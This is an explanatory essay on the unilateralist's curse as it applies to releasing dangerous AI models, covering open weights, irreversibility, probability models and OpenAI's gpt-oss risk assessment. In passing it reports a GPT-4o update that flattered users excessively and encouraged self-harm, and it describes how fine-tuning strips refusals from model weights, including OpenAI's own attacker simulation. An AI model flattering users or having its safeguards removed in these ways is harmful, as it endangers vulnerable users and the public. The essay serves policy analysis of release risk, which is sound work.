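# The unilateralist's curse and the case for a single authority over releases of dangerous AI

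## What it means to release an AI model, and which releases cannot be undone

The unilateralist's curse arises when several people or organisations can each take the same step without asking the others. If each acts on its own guess about whether the step would do good, the most optimistic one goes ahead, and the group takes the step more often than it should. The idea comes from philosophy, and in AI policy it bears on whether releasing a dangerous model should need permission from one body or be left to whichever company, state or individual holds the model. A bad step does the most damage when nobody can reverse it, so the seriousness of the problem depends heavily on what a release hands over and how much of it the releaser can take back.

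### Weights and hosted access

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored mostly as a very large file of numbers, called the model weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running it over huge quantities of text and adjusting the numbers little by little until its answers are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that drew on more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

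Running the finished weights costs a tiny fraction of what it costs to train them. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, one of the strongest downloadable models of its day, needed at least eight high-end graphics chips, or about $200,000 of hardware at early 2025 prices. A small model derived from the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 ran on a personal computer. People without the chips can rent them, so anyone with the weights has most of what the training money bought.

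Under hosted access, the developer keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Users send requests through a website, an app or a programming interface, but never receive the weights. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open-weight models are now Chinese, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, and that they trail the best closed models by months. People often call open-weight models "open source", but the term is loose because most developers withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can run and alter the models but could not rebuild them from scratch. Intermediate arrangements include staged access, in which a developer opens a model to successively larger groups.

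### What the releaser can take back

A developer that hosts its model can still update the filters, watch how people use the model, revoke someone's access, or shut the system down (Zhang, 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Once someone has downloaded the model, the developer can't do any of this with that copy.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which has since been downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. If testers had found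 a comparable fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have posted a corrected version, but it could not have made anyone switch to it.

Hugging Face can delete a model from its site, and Bengio and colleagues think that this deters many casual wrongdoers, but a determined one will look for a copy that somebody has saved or posted elsewhere. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe an asymmetry as a defining feature of the subject: a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. A developer in doubt can therefore wait, though this forgoes whatever good the model would have done in the meantime, which may be considerable.

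Hosted access is not perfectly reversible either. When a developer ends it, users keep the answers they already have, including any working attack code. Rivals can also collect answers in bulk and train their own model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based AI firms had done this on an industrial scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). If the agencies are right, rivals have copied some of these models' capability, and the original developers cannot withdraw it. How much they have copied is hard to judge from outside.

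Publishing a method, such as a training recipe or a way of getting better answers out of an existing model, differs from releasing a model. Readers can't run a method as they could a downloaded file. They need chips, data and skilled people to put it into practice, which delays its use somewhat and limits who can use it. But a method does not go out of date along with one model, since the same recipe may well work on the next, larger one. Withdrawing the paper would achieve even less than deleting a model file from Hugging Face, because its readers would still know the method.

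A leak can give others a model's weights or the method behind it without the developer deciding to release either. Once leaked weights are on public sites, the effect is the same as an open-weight release, even though the developer didn't intend one. If a thief keeps the weights private, fewer people have them, but those people may plan to do worse things with them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers. A thief can also take a model that its developer had judged too dangerous to publish and had not yet prepared for outside use.

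### How a model can change after release

Developers protect a hosted model in two ways. They add filters, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the harmful ones, and they train the model itself to refuse dangerous requests. Someone who runs downloaded weights can leave out the filters. The refusals depend on the weights, the same numbers that determine everything else the model does. Anyone with the file can alter those numbers by fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on chosen examples. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) reports findings from the UK's AI Security Institute that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough. Casper and colleagues write of thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened the safeguards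 by accident.

Attempts to build more durable safeguards into models have had modest results. One approach trains a model to forget dangerous knowledge so that later training cannot easily restore it. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best versions withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better (ten times better, in one result that Bengio and colleagues cite), though it may also leave the model without some useful knowledge.

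*The Open-Weight Paradox* objects to treating all this as a problem of open weights, since many companies also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service. Researchers used fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from both OpenAI's hosted GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's downloadable Llama 2. So hosting a model does not make it safe, but a host can still inspect the examples a customer sends in, close the account, or stop selling the service, while Meta could do none of this about downloaded copies of Llama 2.

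A released model can also become more capable. Bengio and colleagues found that a growing share of progress in AI comes from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as refining a model for particular tasks or letting it use more computing power before answering. Anyone with the weights can apply techniques invented after the model's release. A model that seems harmless in tests before release may therefore become dangerous later, because the tests establish only a lower limit on what others may eventually get it to do. David Krueger, a professor of machine learning whom Zhang quotes, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer that hosts its model can test it again in six months and act on the result, but one that lets others download the weights has to estimate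 the model's capabilities correctly before release.

### What openness risks and what it gives

For release policy, a dangerous model is one that could seriously help with attacks that could hurt a great many people. Most models are nowhere near that. Zhang identifies two threats as the most prominent in the literature: cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reported in April 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser, and had written working exploits without human guidance. This account comes from *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) by Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models itself. The evidence on biological weapons is more indirect. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models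 with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help. For both cyberattacks and biological weapons, what matters is marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other tools already make possible.

Openness has substantial and fairly concrete benefits. Tse and colleagues, who work at the safety organisation Concordia AI and at Z.ai, the developer of GLM, describe them in detail. Outsiders can audit an open model and check the developer's claims about it. Some research into how models work requires the weights, which a hosted interface does not provide. An organisation with sensitive records can run the model on its own premises. Smaller firms and poorer countries can build on work they could never have paid for, which gives the largest developers some competition. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair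 Institute regards preventing a mass concentration of power as the clearest argument for open models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of reporting by MIT Technology Review.

Open weights also help people who defend against cyberattacks. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, Hugging Face used open-weight models in its investigation because the guardrails on advanced closed models had misclassified its reverse engineering as an attack (CBS News, *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*). The security researcher Niels Provos, in an essay summarised by Noqta, counts it as an advantage that no political order can revoke open weights. He points to users who lost hosted access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 overnight.

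It is much less clear how far these benefits count in favour of releasing a *dangerous* model. Tse and colleagues cite Bengio and colleagues for the view that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk of releasing weights. But Bengio and colleagues apply this only to models that are not capable enough to be dangerous, and even then they say it depends on the decision-makers' tolerance for risk. There is little dispute about harmless models. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the best-known critic of open releases at the frontier, calls such models "a public good" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026).

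The main disagreement is over whether capable open models help defenders more than attackers. In July 2026 a group of companies defended open weights in an open letter to the US government. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. The signatories argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders never notice. Anthropic did not sign. Amodei replied that biology may heavily favour attackers, because a capable model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years even in the best case. He asked for safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said he was not seeking a ban. Thinking Machines Lab considers the net effect on security uncertain.

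The case for openness looks stronger in cybersecurity than in biology, because a software company can send out a patch far faster than anyone can develop and distribute a vaccine. Even in cybersecurity the case is not overwhelming, because someone has to install the patch and an attacker needs only one vulnerability. A single model may also be good at both subjects. Whoever decides on its release then has to weigh a probable gain in cybersecurity against a possible disaster in biology, and careful people will reach different conclusions.

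Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. About a month later, in late September, Anthropic argued in a report that the model poses a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone can download and modify it, according to *Media Monitor*. Whether or not Anthropic is right, the weights were already public when it made this argument.

### Who can release

A decider is anyone who can make a given release without another's consent. Companies are the obvious deciders, and they vary a good deal in how much they test their models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observe in *Beyond the Binary* that one company can freely publish, after minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to open. States are deciders when they own a model or control the company that does. Academic groups have also released models (the research collaboration BigScience published its BLOOM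 model with weights, data and code), and they are at least as likely to publish a method as a model. Deciders also include insiders who leak and thieves who break in.

The actors who could release a frontier model therefore outnumber the companies able to train one, since they include every employee who could copy the file and every intruder who could reach it. Even more people may be able to release a method, because other researchers can arrive at the same idea on their own. These actors also face different pressures. A company risks losing its reputation and customers. An insider may leak a model because they believe the public ought to have it, and a thief is free of nearly all the legal and commercial constraints that hold a developer back.

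Suppose five companies finish models of about the same strength within a few months of each other. Each tests its own model and judges whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Four conclude that it would do more harm, and offer only hosted access. The fifth interprets similar results more optimistically and publishes its weights. The capability is then public even if the other four never publish, and the fifth company cannot undo the release if it changes its mind a month later. Since any one company can release the capability, this raises the questions of who in effect decides and whether a single body should decide instead.

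## Why the most optimistic actor decides

The fifth company decided for everyone, though the other four had given it no authority over them, because its estimate happened to be the highest and one release was enough. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) calculated how often a group in this position will do something it should not have done. They call a situation unilateralist when any one of several deciders can take, or block, a step that affects all.

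### The model

Suppose that N deciders are each considering the same release. Its total value to everyone is V, which is negative if the release is harmful and positive if it is good. V is the same whoever makes the release. Nobody knows V, so each decider estimates it, with an error that may be positive or negative and is independent of the others' errors. A decider makes the release if its estimate is above zero.

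When V is negative, a decider goes wrong only if its error is big enough to lift the estimate above zero, which means that the error must exceed −V. Write F(x) for the probability that an error is x or less. The probability that one decider wrongly releases is then

p = 1 − F(−V)

The group avoids the harm only if every decider declines. Each declines with probability 1 − p, and since the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply. The chance that at least one decider releases is therefore

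1 − (1 − p)^N

To put numbers in, let the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of them lie between −1 and +1. Let V be −1, which makes the harm about as large as a typical error. A decider now releases wrongly only if it overestimates the value by more than 1, and this happens 15.9% of the time. That is a respectable record, since each decider acting alone would withhold roughly five in six such releases. But with five deciders the chance of a harmful release is 57.8%. It is 49.9% with four, 82.2% with ten and 96.8% with twenty. (Bostrom and colleagues write that it passes 50% for just four, which is a rounding.)

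The group does so much worse than its members because the highest estimate decides the outcome. The largest of five independent errors of this kind averages about 1.16, so the most optimistic of five deciders will, on average, value a release worth −1 at about +0.16. In this example, someone can think the release worthwhile without any unusual bad luck.

### How the risk changes with the numbers

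The table gives the chance of a harmful release for three levels of harm, with the standard deviation of the errors kept at 1.

| Deciders | V = −0.5 | V = −1 | V = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Each extra decider raises the probability of a release by less than the one before. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse*, the working paper that preceded the article, that this probability still approaches certainty as N grows. The one exception is when errors have a ceiling. If nobody could overestimate a release's value by as much as 1, nobody would make a release worth −1, however many deciders there were.

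In AI, the number of actors able to release a dangerous capability, N, can be larger than it looks from inside one company. Zhang reports that when OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, the model came within 1.2 percentage points of the company's best closed model on practical knowledge relevant to biological risk. DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 performed comparably. So at least three developers had models with roughly this capability, and all three released them.

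The size of the errors matters as much as the size of the harm, because the result depends only on the ratio between them. Doubling the standard deviation while V stays at −1 gives the figures in the −0.5 column, and halving it gives those in the −2 column. If five deciders could halve their errors, perhaps through better testing, the chance of a harmful release would fall from 57.8% to 10.9%, which is lower than the 15.9% for a single decider with the original errors. Better evidence might therefore reduce the risk more than having fewer deciders would.

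Very harmful releases are the least likely to happen, but the expected loss also depends on how harmful they are, so the working paper multiplies the probability of release by V. With five deciders, the expected loss is 0.42 for a release worth −0.5, 0.58 for one worth −1 and 0.22 for one worth −2. Mildly harmful releases nearly always happen but do little damage, while disastrous ones are so plainly bad that even the most optimistic decider usually recognizes it. The expected loss is greatest when the harm is about as large as the typical error in judging it. This is reassuring about disasters only if people can judge them fairly accurately, because large errors let severe harms through as well.

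By contrast, five independent deciders will hardly ever miss a good release. If V is +1, all five would have to underestimate it badly, and the chance of that is about 0.01%.

### Good motives and unbiased judgement

Every decider in the model wants only the common good, but they disagree about whether the release serves it, and any one who thinks it does can act alone. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a group of vaccine researchers who accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publication is too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference, for no selfish reason, because he believes that publication would help people prepare defences. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* makes the same point about biology in general, warning that it takes "just one well-meaning scientist" to release dangerous information irreversibly.

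A real case is Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. He assumed, correctly, that others could discover the same thing, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he judged that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which started the British bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Selfish actors would add a further problem, because what benefits them may harm everyone else, but asking actors to be more public-spirited does not remove the problem Rotblat faced.

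Nor does the curse need deciders who lean towards optimism. Their errors average zero, and any one of them is as likely to underestimate the release as to overestimate it. The lean comes from the way the group turns estimates into action. Four cautious estimates have no effect once a fifth decider has acted, so only the highest estimate counts, and the highest of several unbiased estimates is usually too high. (Errors that are biased, or that several deciders share, change the figures.)

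### Why irreversibility makes it worse

The curse also affects steps that people can undo, but less severely. Bostrom and colleagues mention the resources wasted on reversing mistakes, the damage done before anyone notices, and the possibility that one party keeps doing what another keeps undoing. A developer that offers hosted access by mistake can withdraw it, but no one can recall published weights, so the first mistaken release by any decider is permanent.

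The basic model assumes that each decider judges only once. In practice, a company that declines to release in March can reconsider in September, just as Rotblat first stayed silent and later changed his mind. If each of the five deciders makes a second assessment with errors independent of the first, the effect is the same as having ten deciders, and the chance of a harmful release rises from 57.8% to 82.2%. Real second assessments repeat much of the first one's reasoning, so the true increase would be smaller. The risk would still rise, because deciders can reverse a refusal but not a release, and each reassessment gives them another chance to release by mistake.

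### The hydrogen bomb and the rabbits

Bostrom and colleagues also offer two historical examples. In the late 1970s only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb works, and each kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that this secrecy was fuelling the Cold War by leaving nuclear policy to a small elite. They pieced the mechanism together and published it in 1979, after the US government had delayed the article in court. They accepted that publication might help other countries build the bomb but judged the benefit greater.

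This fits the model quite well, although the governments' silence is weak evidence about the common good, since each had an obvious interest of its own in secrecy. The magazine also worked from public sources, so many more people than the four governments could have done the same, and counting only the governments would have put N far too low. Bostrom and colleagues think it is perhaps too soon to say whether publication was a mistake.

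They are more confident about the case of Thomas Austin, a landowner who had rabbits shipped from England to Australia in 1859 and reportedly said that a few of them "could do little harm". The rabbits multiplied and ruined huge areas of farmland. They say many others could have introduced rabbits, but Austin took it upon himself to do it.

Later genetic work complicates the story. *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia* (Alves, Carneiro and colleagues, 2022) compared DNA from 187 rabbits and confirmed that Austin's consignment of 24 started the invasion. But settlers had been bringing rabbits to the mainland since 1788. Those animals were mostly domestic, and their descendants died out or stayed local, while Austin's had wild ancestry and spread across the continent. Many people had released rabbits, so Austin did not act alone after everyone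 else had weighed the risk and held back. His rabbits happened to be the dangerous kind. The case is strong evidence that one person can change a continent irreversibly, but it gives little support to the claim that the most optimistic of many careful judges decides.

### The winner's curse in auctions

Economists had long known of a similar problem, called the winner's curse. Suppose five firms bid for the right to drill in an oil field. The oil is worth much the same to all of them, but each has to estimate how much there is. The firm with the highest estimate tends to bid the most, and if the average estimate is about right, the winner has paid too much. More bidders make the problem worse. The unilateralist's curse has the same structure, except that the actor who releases too readily is trying to benefit everyone rather than make a profit, and the loss falls on everyone rather than mainly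 on that actor.

Both curses depend on people overlooking what others' behaviour reveals. *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021) uses a model of the winner's curse by the economists Eyster and Rabin, in which bidders overlook that their rivals' bids depend on what those rivals know about the item. A bidder who avoided this mistake would ask what the item is likely to be worth *given that everyone else bid less*. *The Model Selection Curse* (2018) describes this reasoning as inference from a "pivotal event", the situation in which one's own choice makes a difference. The same idea appears in voting theory.

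A decider's choice matters only if all the others decline, because otherwise the release happens anyway. Suppose that, before looking at the evidence, a decider thinks values of −1 (harmful) and +1 (good) equally likely, and that the other four follow their own estimates. All four will decline 50.1% of the time if the release is harmful, but only about 0.06% of the time if it is good. Their refusal therefore favours the harmful value by about 790 to 1, while an estimate of +1 by the decider favours the good value by only about 7 to 1. A decider that releases on the basis of its own estimate ignores the much stronger evidence from the others' refusal.

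*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an online response to Bostrom and colleagues, builds on this to argue that the curse afflicts only deciders who reason naively. It accepts the original formula, and the original abstract does state the condition that each agent "acts on her own personal judgment". Deciders who thought about the pivotal event would hold back more, for instance by raising their threshold, but would still make mistakes.

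How naive real deciders are is an empirical question. The response cites a 2003 study by Hendricks and colleagues, which found that firms bid with impressive rationality in US federal auctions. That is encouraging, but firms that bid regularly see what their purchases turn out to be worth and can learn from overpaying. A developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model has had little such practice, and even a single bad release may do unacceptable harm.

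### Condorcet's jury theorem

The curse seems at odds with a famous result in favour of groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority is even more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues put the theorem in terms of the average estimate, which tends to get closer to the truth as more people contribute, and they call the curse the theorem's "obverse".

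When a release is worth −1, each of the five deciders is right 84.1% of the time. The average of their estimates would be above zero only about 1.3% of the time, whereas the highest estimate would be above zero 57.8% of the time. With ten deciders, the average would mislead them less than 0.1% of the time, but the chance of a harmful release by someone acting alone would rise to 82.2%. Extra deciders bring extra information, so a group that combines its judgements (by averaging or, more crudely, by majority vote) becomes more accurate as it grows. Having more people assess a release is therefore harmless, and even useful, but the risk of a harmful release rises with the number who can act without the others.

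### When anyone can block

Some actions require everyone's agreement, so any one decider can stop them. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with the Norse myth of Baldr, whom the goddess of the underworld would release only if every object in the world wept for him. One giantess did not weep, so he stayed in the underworld. Similarly, any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes serve national interests, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge, but others may come from honest disagreement about what would do good.

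When any one decider can block a step, the same mathematics applies with the sign reversed. The most pessimistic decider settles the matter, and too little happens. Suppose five deciders with the usual errors consider a step worth +1. Each has a 15.9% chance of underestimating it enough to block it, so the chance that at least one blocks it is 57.8%. A step worth −1 would go ahead only if all five misjudged it, about once in 10,000 cases. Requiring unanimous consent for AI releases would therefore replace a strong tendency to release too much with an equally strong tendency to release too little. Bostrom and colleagues count both as forms of the unilateralist's curse, and under their principle of conformity, deciders should be slower to block alone as well as slower to act alone.

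### Where the curse matters most

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016), Stuart Armstrong accepts the mathematics but asks how often the curse matters in practice. The original paper gives the example of one country in twenty spraying sulphates into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet after the other nineteen have decided against it. Armstrong finds it very unlikely that a single city would begin such a project over the world's objections, even if it could afford to. International problems of this kind usually lead to long and tedious negotiations in which the parties share information and estimates. Society has often built institutions that contain the curse without knowing about it.

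Sometimes it is better for people to act on their own optimism. Armstrong describes a researcher whose computer screening finds a promising malaria drug but also warns of possible side effects. The researcher should almost certainly pass it on, because the later stages of drug development exist largely to catch such dangers. Likewise, most entrepreneurs overrate their ideas, and the economy benefits from their trying anyway. In the model's terms, the drug researcher isn't really a decider, since others still have to approve the drug before it reaches patients.

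Armstrong thinks the curse deserves attention in three areas: small chances of extreme harm, activities that governments regulate poorly, and new technologies. Rare disasters leave little data, so estimates depend heavily on each person's theory and differ widely, as in the large-error case in the table. His example is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, where scientists relied on safety reviews designed for ordinary risks. His example of poor regulation is leaded petrol in the 1920s, when governments were not equipped to catch the harm. With new technologies, he worries most about large companies, because they can bring a product to so many people at once that regulators may be unable to withdraw it.

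He named future AI, though not the AI of 2016, as a case that combines all three. He bases his reassurance about geoengineering on his sense of how international politics works, and offers no data on how often institutions have failed to stop a determined optimist. But his drug example is useful because it suggests asking, for any release, whether somebody can still catch the mistake afterwards.

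## How well AI releases fit the model

Nobody can catch a mistake after an open-weight release, so by Armstrong's test the curse should matter a good deal for dangerous AI. But the 57.8% chance that one of five deciders makes a harmful release rests on assumptions that AI developers clearly don't meet. Their errors are not independent, they do not act only for the common good, and one developer's release often changes the effect of the next. Some of these differences weaken the curse, while others make the outcome worse than the model predicts.

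### Shared tests and shared mistakes

Developers who look for dangerous capabilities use much the same methods. Zhang lists automated tests, attempts by experts to get harmful answers from a model, and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. When OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b, it used several public sets of biology questions and ran more tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's methods. Rivals can use the same question sets and consult the same experts.

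If a test misses a danger, everyone who relies on it makes the same error. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, concede that most of OpenAI's tests were harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. If a stand-in is harder than the real task, every developer that uses it will think its model is safer than it is.

To see what this does to the result, suppose that each decider's error has two parts of equal weight, one that all five share (call it C) and one of its own. The errors then have a correlation of 0.5. For any given value of C the five remaining errors are independent, so the earlier formula still works, and the chance of a harmful release is its average over all the values C might take:

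1 − E[F(√2 − C)^5]

Here E is that average, and V is −1 as before. The answer is 41.4%, about what three independent deciders would produce. With a correlation of 0.9, it is 25.8%. If the errors are identical, the five deciders act as one, and the figure is 15.9%.

The 0.5 is only an illustration, because the overlap between developers' errors is hard to measure, though it surely isn't complete. Zhang finds that they make inconsistent and often unstated assumptions about who might misuse a model, so two developers could get the same score and draw opposite conclusions.

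Shared errors weaken the curse, but they also make agreement less informative. With a correlation of 0.5, the average of five estimates would mistake a release worth −1 for a good one 9.8% of the time, compared with 1.3% if the errors were independent. A comment on *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinion from the same guru. The guru's view would appear to have broad support, though only one person had thought about it. Agreement among four developers that approve a release after running the same flawed test would be similarly misleading.

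### Revenue, rivalry and values

The model assumes that deciders care only about the public good, but companies also want revenue and fear falling behind. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, warn that biases may lead companies to overrate their own safeguards and underrate their rivals', and that competition can make this worse. They do not measure the effect, but its direction is plausible.

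Suppose bad incentives lead every decider to overestimate a release's value by 0.5, on top of random error. A single decider then goes ahead with a release worth −1 in 30.9% of cases instead of 15.9%, and at least one of five deciders does so in 84.2% instead of 57.8%. With five deciders, the extra 26 points come from the incentives, not the curse. Making companies pay for the harm they cause might reduce this increase. Asking them to be modest about their own judgement probably would not, because the principle of conformity is meant for people who are trying to serve the common good. Pooling the estimates would also help less, since the average of five would now be wrong 13.2% of the time.

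Commercial pressure can also favour keeping weights private, as it does for a company that sells hosted access. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* reports that the leading American developers do not open even their older models, partly because they fear distillation. The Hindustan Times editorial *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* finds interests on both sides of the debate. Meta's open Llama models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, and Nvidia sells chips to more customers if there are many small developers. Anthropic's preferred remedies, such as chip controls and compulsory safety tests, favour companies that already own a lot of computing power.

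These opposite biases would cancel out in an average, but not when anyone can act alone. If two deciders have a reason to publish and overestimate by 0.5, two have a reason to withhold and underestimate by 0.5, and the fifth is unbiased, the chance of a harmful release is 65.0%. This is higher than if nobody were biased, because the two who overestimate add more risk than the two who underestimate remove.

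People can also disagree about a release without anyone making a mistake. *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggests that open weights could be the difference between living as free yeomen and as corporate serfs. Someone who takes that prospect seriously might publish a model that someone more worried about terrorism would withhold, even if they agreed about every test result. In that case, there is no single V for both to estimate. The decider with the most permissive values determines the outcome. Better tests or a more accurate average would not resolve the dispute, because it is partly about who may impose a risk on whom.

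### If most releases do good

The 57.8% applies only to harmful releases. Five deciders almost never fail to release something beneficial, whereas a single decider fails to 15.9% of the time. If most releases are beneficial, letting several deciders act independently may therefore do little harm, and may even be better than leaving the decision to one. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* takes roughly this view of AI, arguing that restrictions on open models now threaten innovation and liberty more than the models threaten security.

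Suppose every candidate release in the running example is worth either +1 or −1. Five deciders who each follow their own estimate do better than one if more than about 73% of the candidates are good. The table shows how this threshold changes with the assumptions about errors. In the last row, the single decider has the same bias as the five.

| Errors | Harmful release made | Good release missed | Five deciders beat one if the share of good candidates exceeds |
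|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 57.8% | 0.01% | 73% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 41.4% | 1.5% | 64% |
| Full correlation | 15.9% | 15.9% | no difference |
| Independent, with a common bias of +0.5 | 84.2% | less than 0.001% | 89% |

It is not implausible that 73% of the candidate models would do net good. The share would surely be higher among all the models anyone might publish, since most are harmless, but nobody proposes that a release authority review small translation models. The relevant candidates are models that might seriously help with a mass attack, and people disagree about how many of those would do net good. The calculation also assumes that a harmful release does as much harm as a good release does good.

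### Marginal risk

In the unilateralist's curse model, a second release changes nothing after the first. Developers rely on a similar idea when they judge a release by its marginal risk. Tse and colleagues write that a new open model adds minimal net risk if it merely repeats what people can already do cheaply with existing tools. The developer of such a model hardly counts as a decider, because the capability is already public.

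Comparing a model with what is already available is a sensible way to avoid pointless restraint, since withholding it would do little good if an equally capable one were on Hugging Face. But Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically, so developers may claim a small marginal risk without having measured it.

A second release can also add harm. Williams and colleagues point out that wrongdoers may not know about the earlier model or may find it hard to switch to. Wrongdoers may also get more from two models with different strengths than from either alone. Harms from ordinary use, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of users. An existing substitute therefore reduces the marginal risk of a release but rarely eliminates it.

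An accurate figure for the risk that one decider adds can be much smaller than the total risk. With four deciders the chance of a harmful release is 49.9%, and with five it is 57.8%, so the fifth decider's readiness to publish adds only about 8 percentage points. The same is true of each of the others. Their five shares add up to about 40 points, so nearly a third of the total risk is not counted in any decider's share.

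*marginal risk is bs*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the concept of marginal risk as an excuse for building dangerous systems. A comment on the post gives the example of three developers who each have an independent 80% chance of doing serious damage. The total risk is 99.2%, but removing any one developer would lower it by only 3.2 percentage points. The example shows that marginal risk is a poor measure of whether a situation is acceptable, but a developer choosing whether to publish still needs to know what difference its own choice will make.

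### OpenAI's gpt-oss decision

OpenAI considered marginal risk with some care before it released gpt-oss-120b. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to the level OpenAI calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful help towards creating known threats. It also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

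To answer the first question, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero while leaving its general ability intact. Then they trained one version to answer biology questions using a web browser and another to solve hacking puzzles. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the biology version beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High level, by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The hacking version gained little from its training, and in simulated computer networks it failed every task unless it had hints.

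For the second question, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss-120b with three Chinese open-weight models: R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of the released version of gpt-oss-120b without a web browser. The version that OpenAI had trained to be dangerous was generally the most capable, and in SecureBio's tests it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than R1-0528 with a browser.

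The comparison was not quite even, because OpenAI had not given the Chinese models the same hostile training. They might have scored higher with it, so the tests may well overstate the difference that gpt-oss-120b made. But the researchers compared only scores, and they admit that a model might also add risk by being easier to run or fine-tune. Many of the differences were no larger than the noise. The researchers judged the marginal risk small but not zero, and OpenAI published the weights partly because of this judgment. METR reviewed the testing methods but not the merits of the release, so the decision to publish remained OpenAI's.

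If no comparable open models had existed, OpenAI would have had to rely on its first question alone. That answer was also reassuring, so gpt-oss-120b is a fairly easy case. The second question would matter much more if a model had crossed the High level and other developers had already published models that had done the same.

### How the baseline moves

Developers compare their models with a baseline of other models, and that baseline changes quickly. Two of the three Chinese models in OpenAI's comparison came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so the baseline rose while OpenAI was still preparing its release. gpt-oss-120b became part of the baseline for everyone else once it was public.

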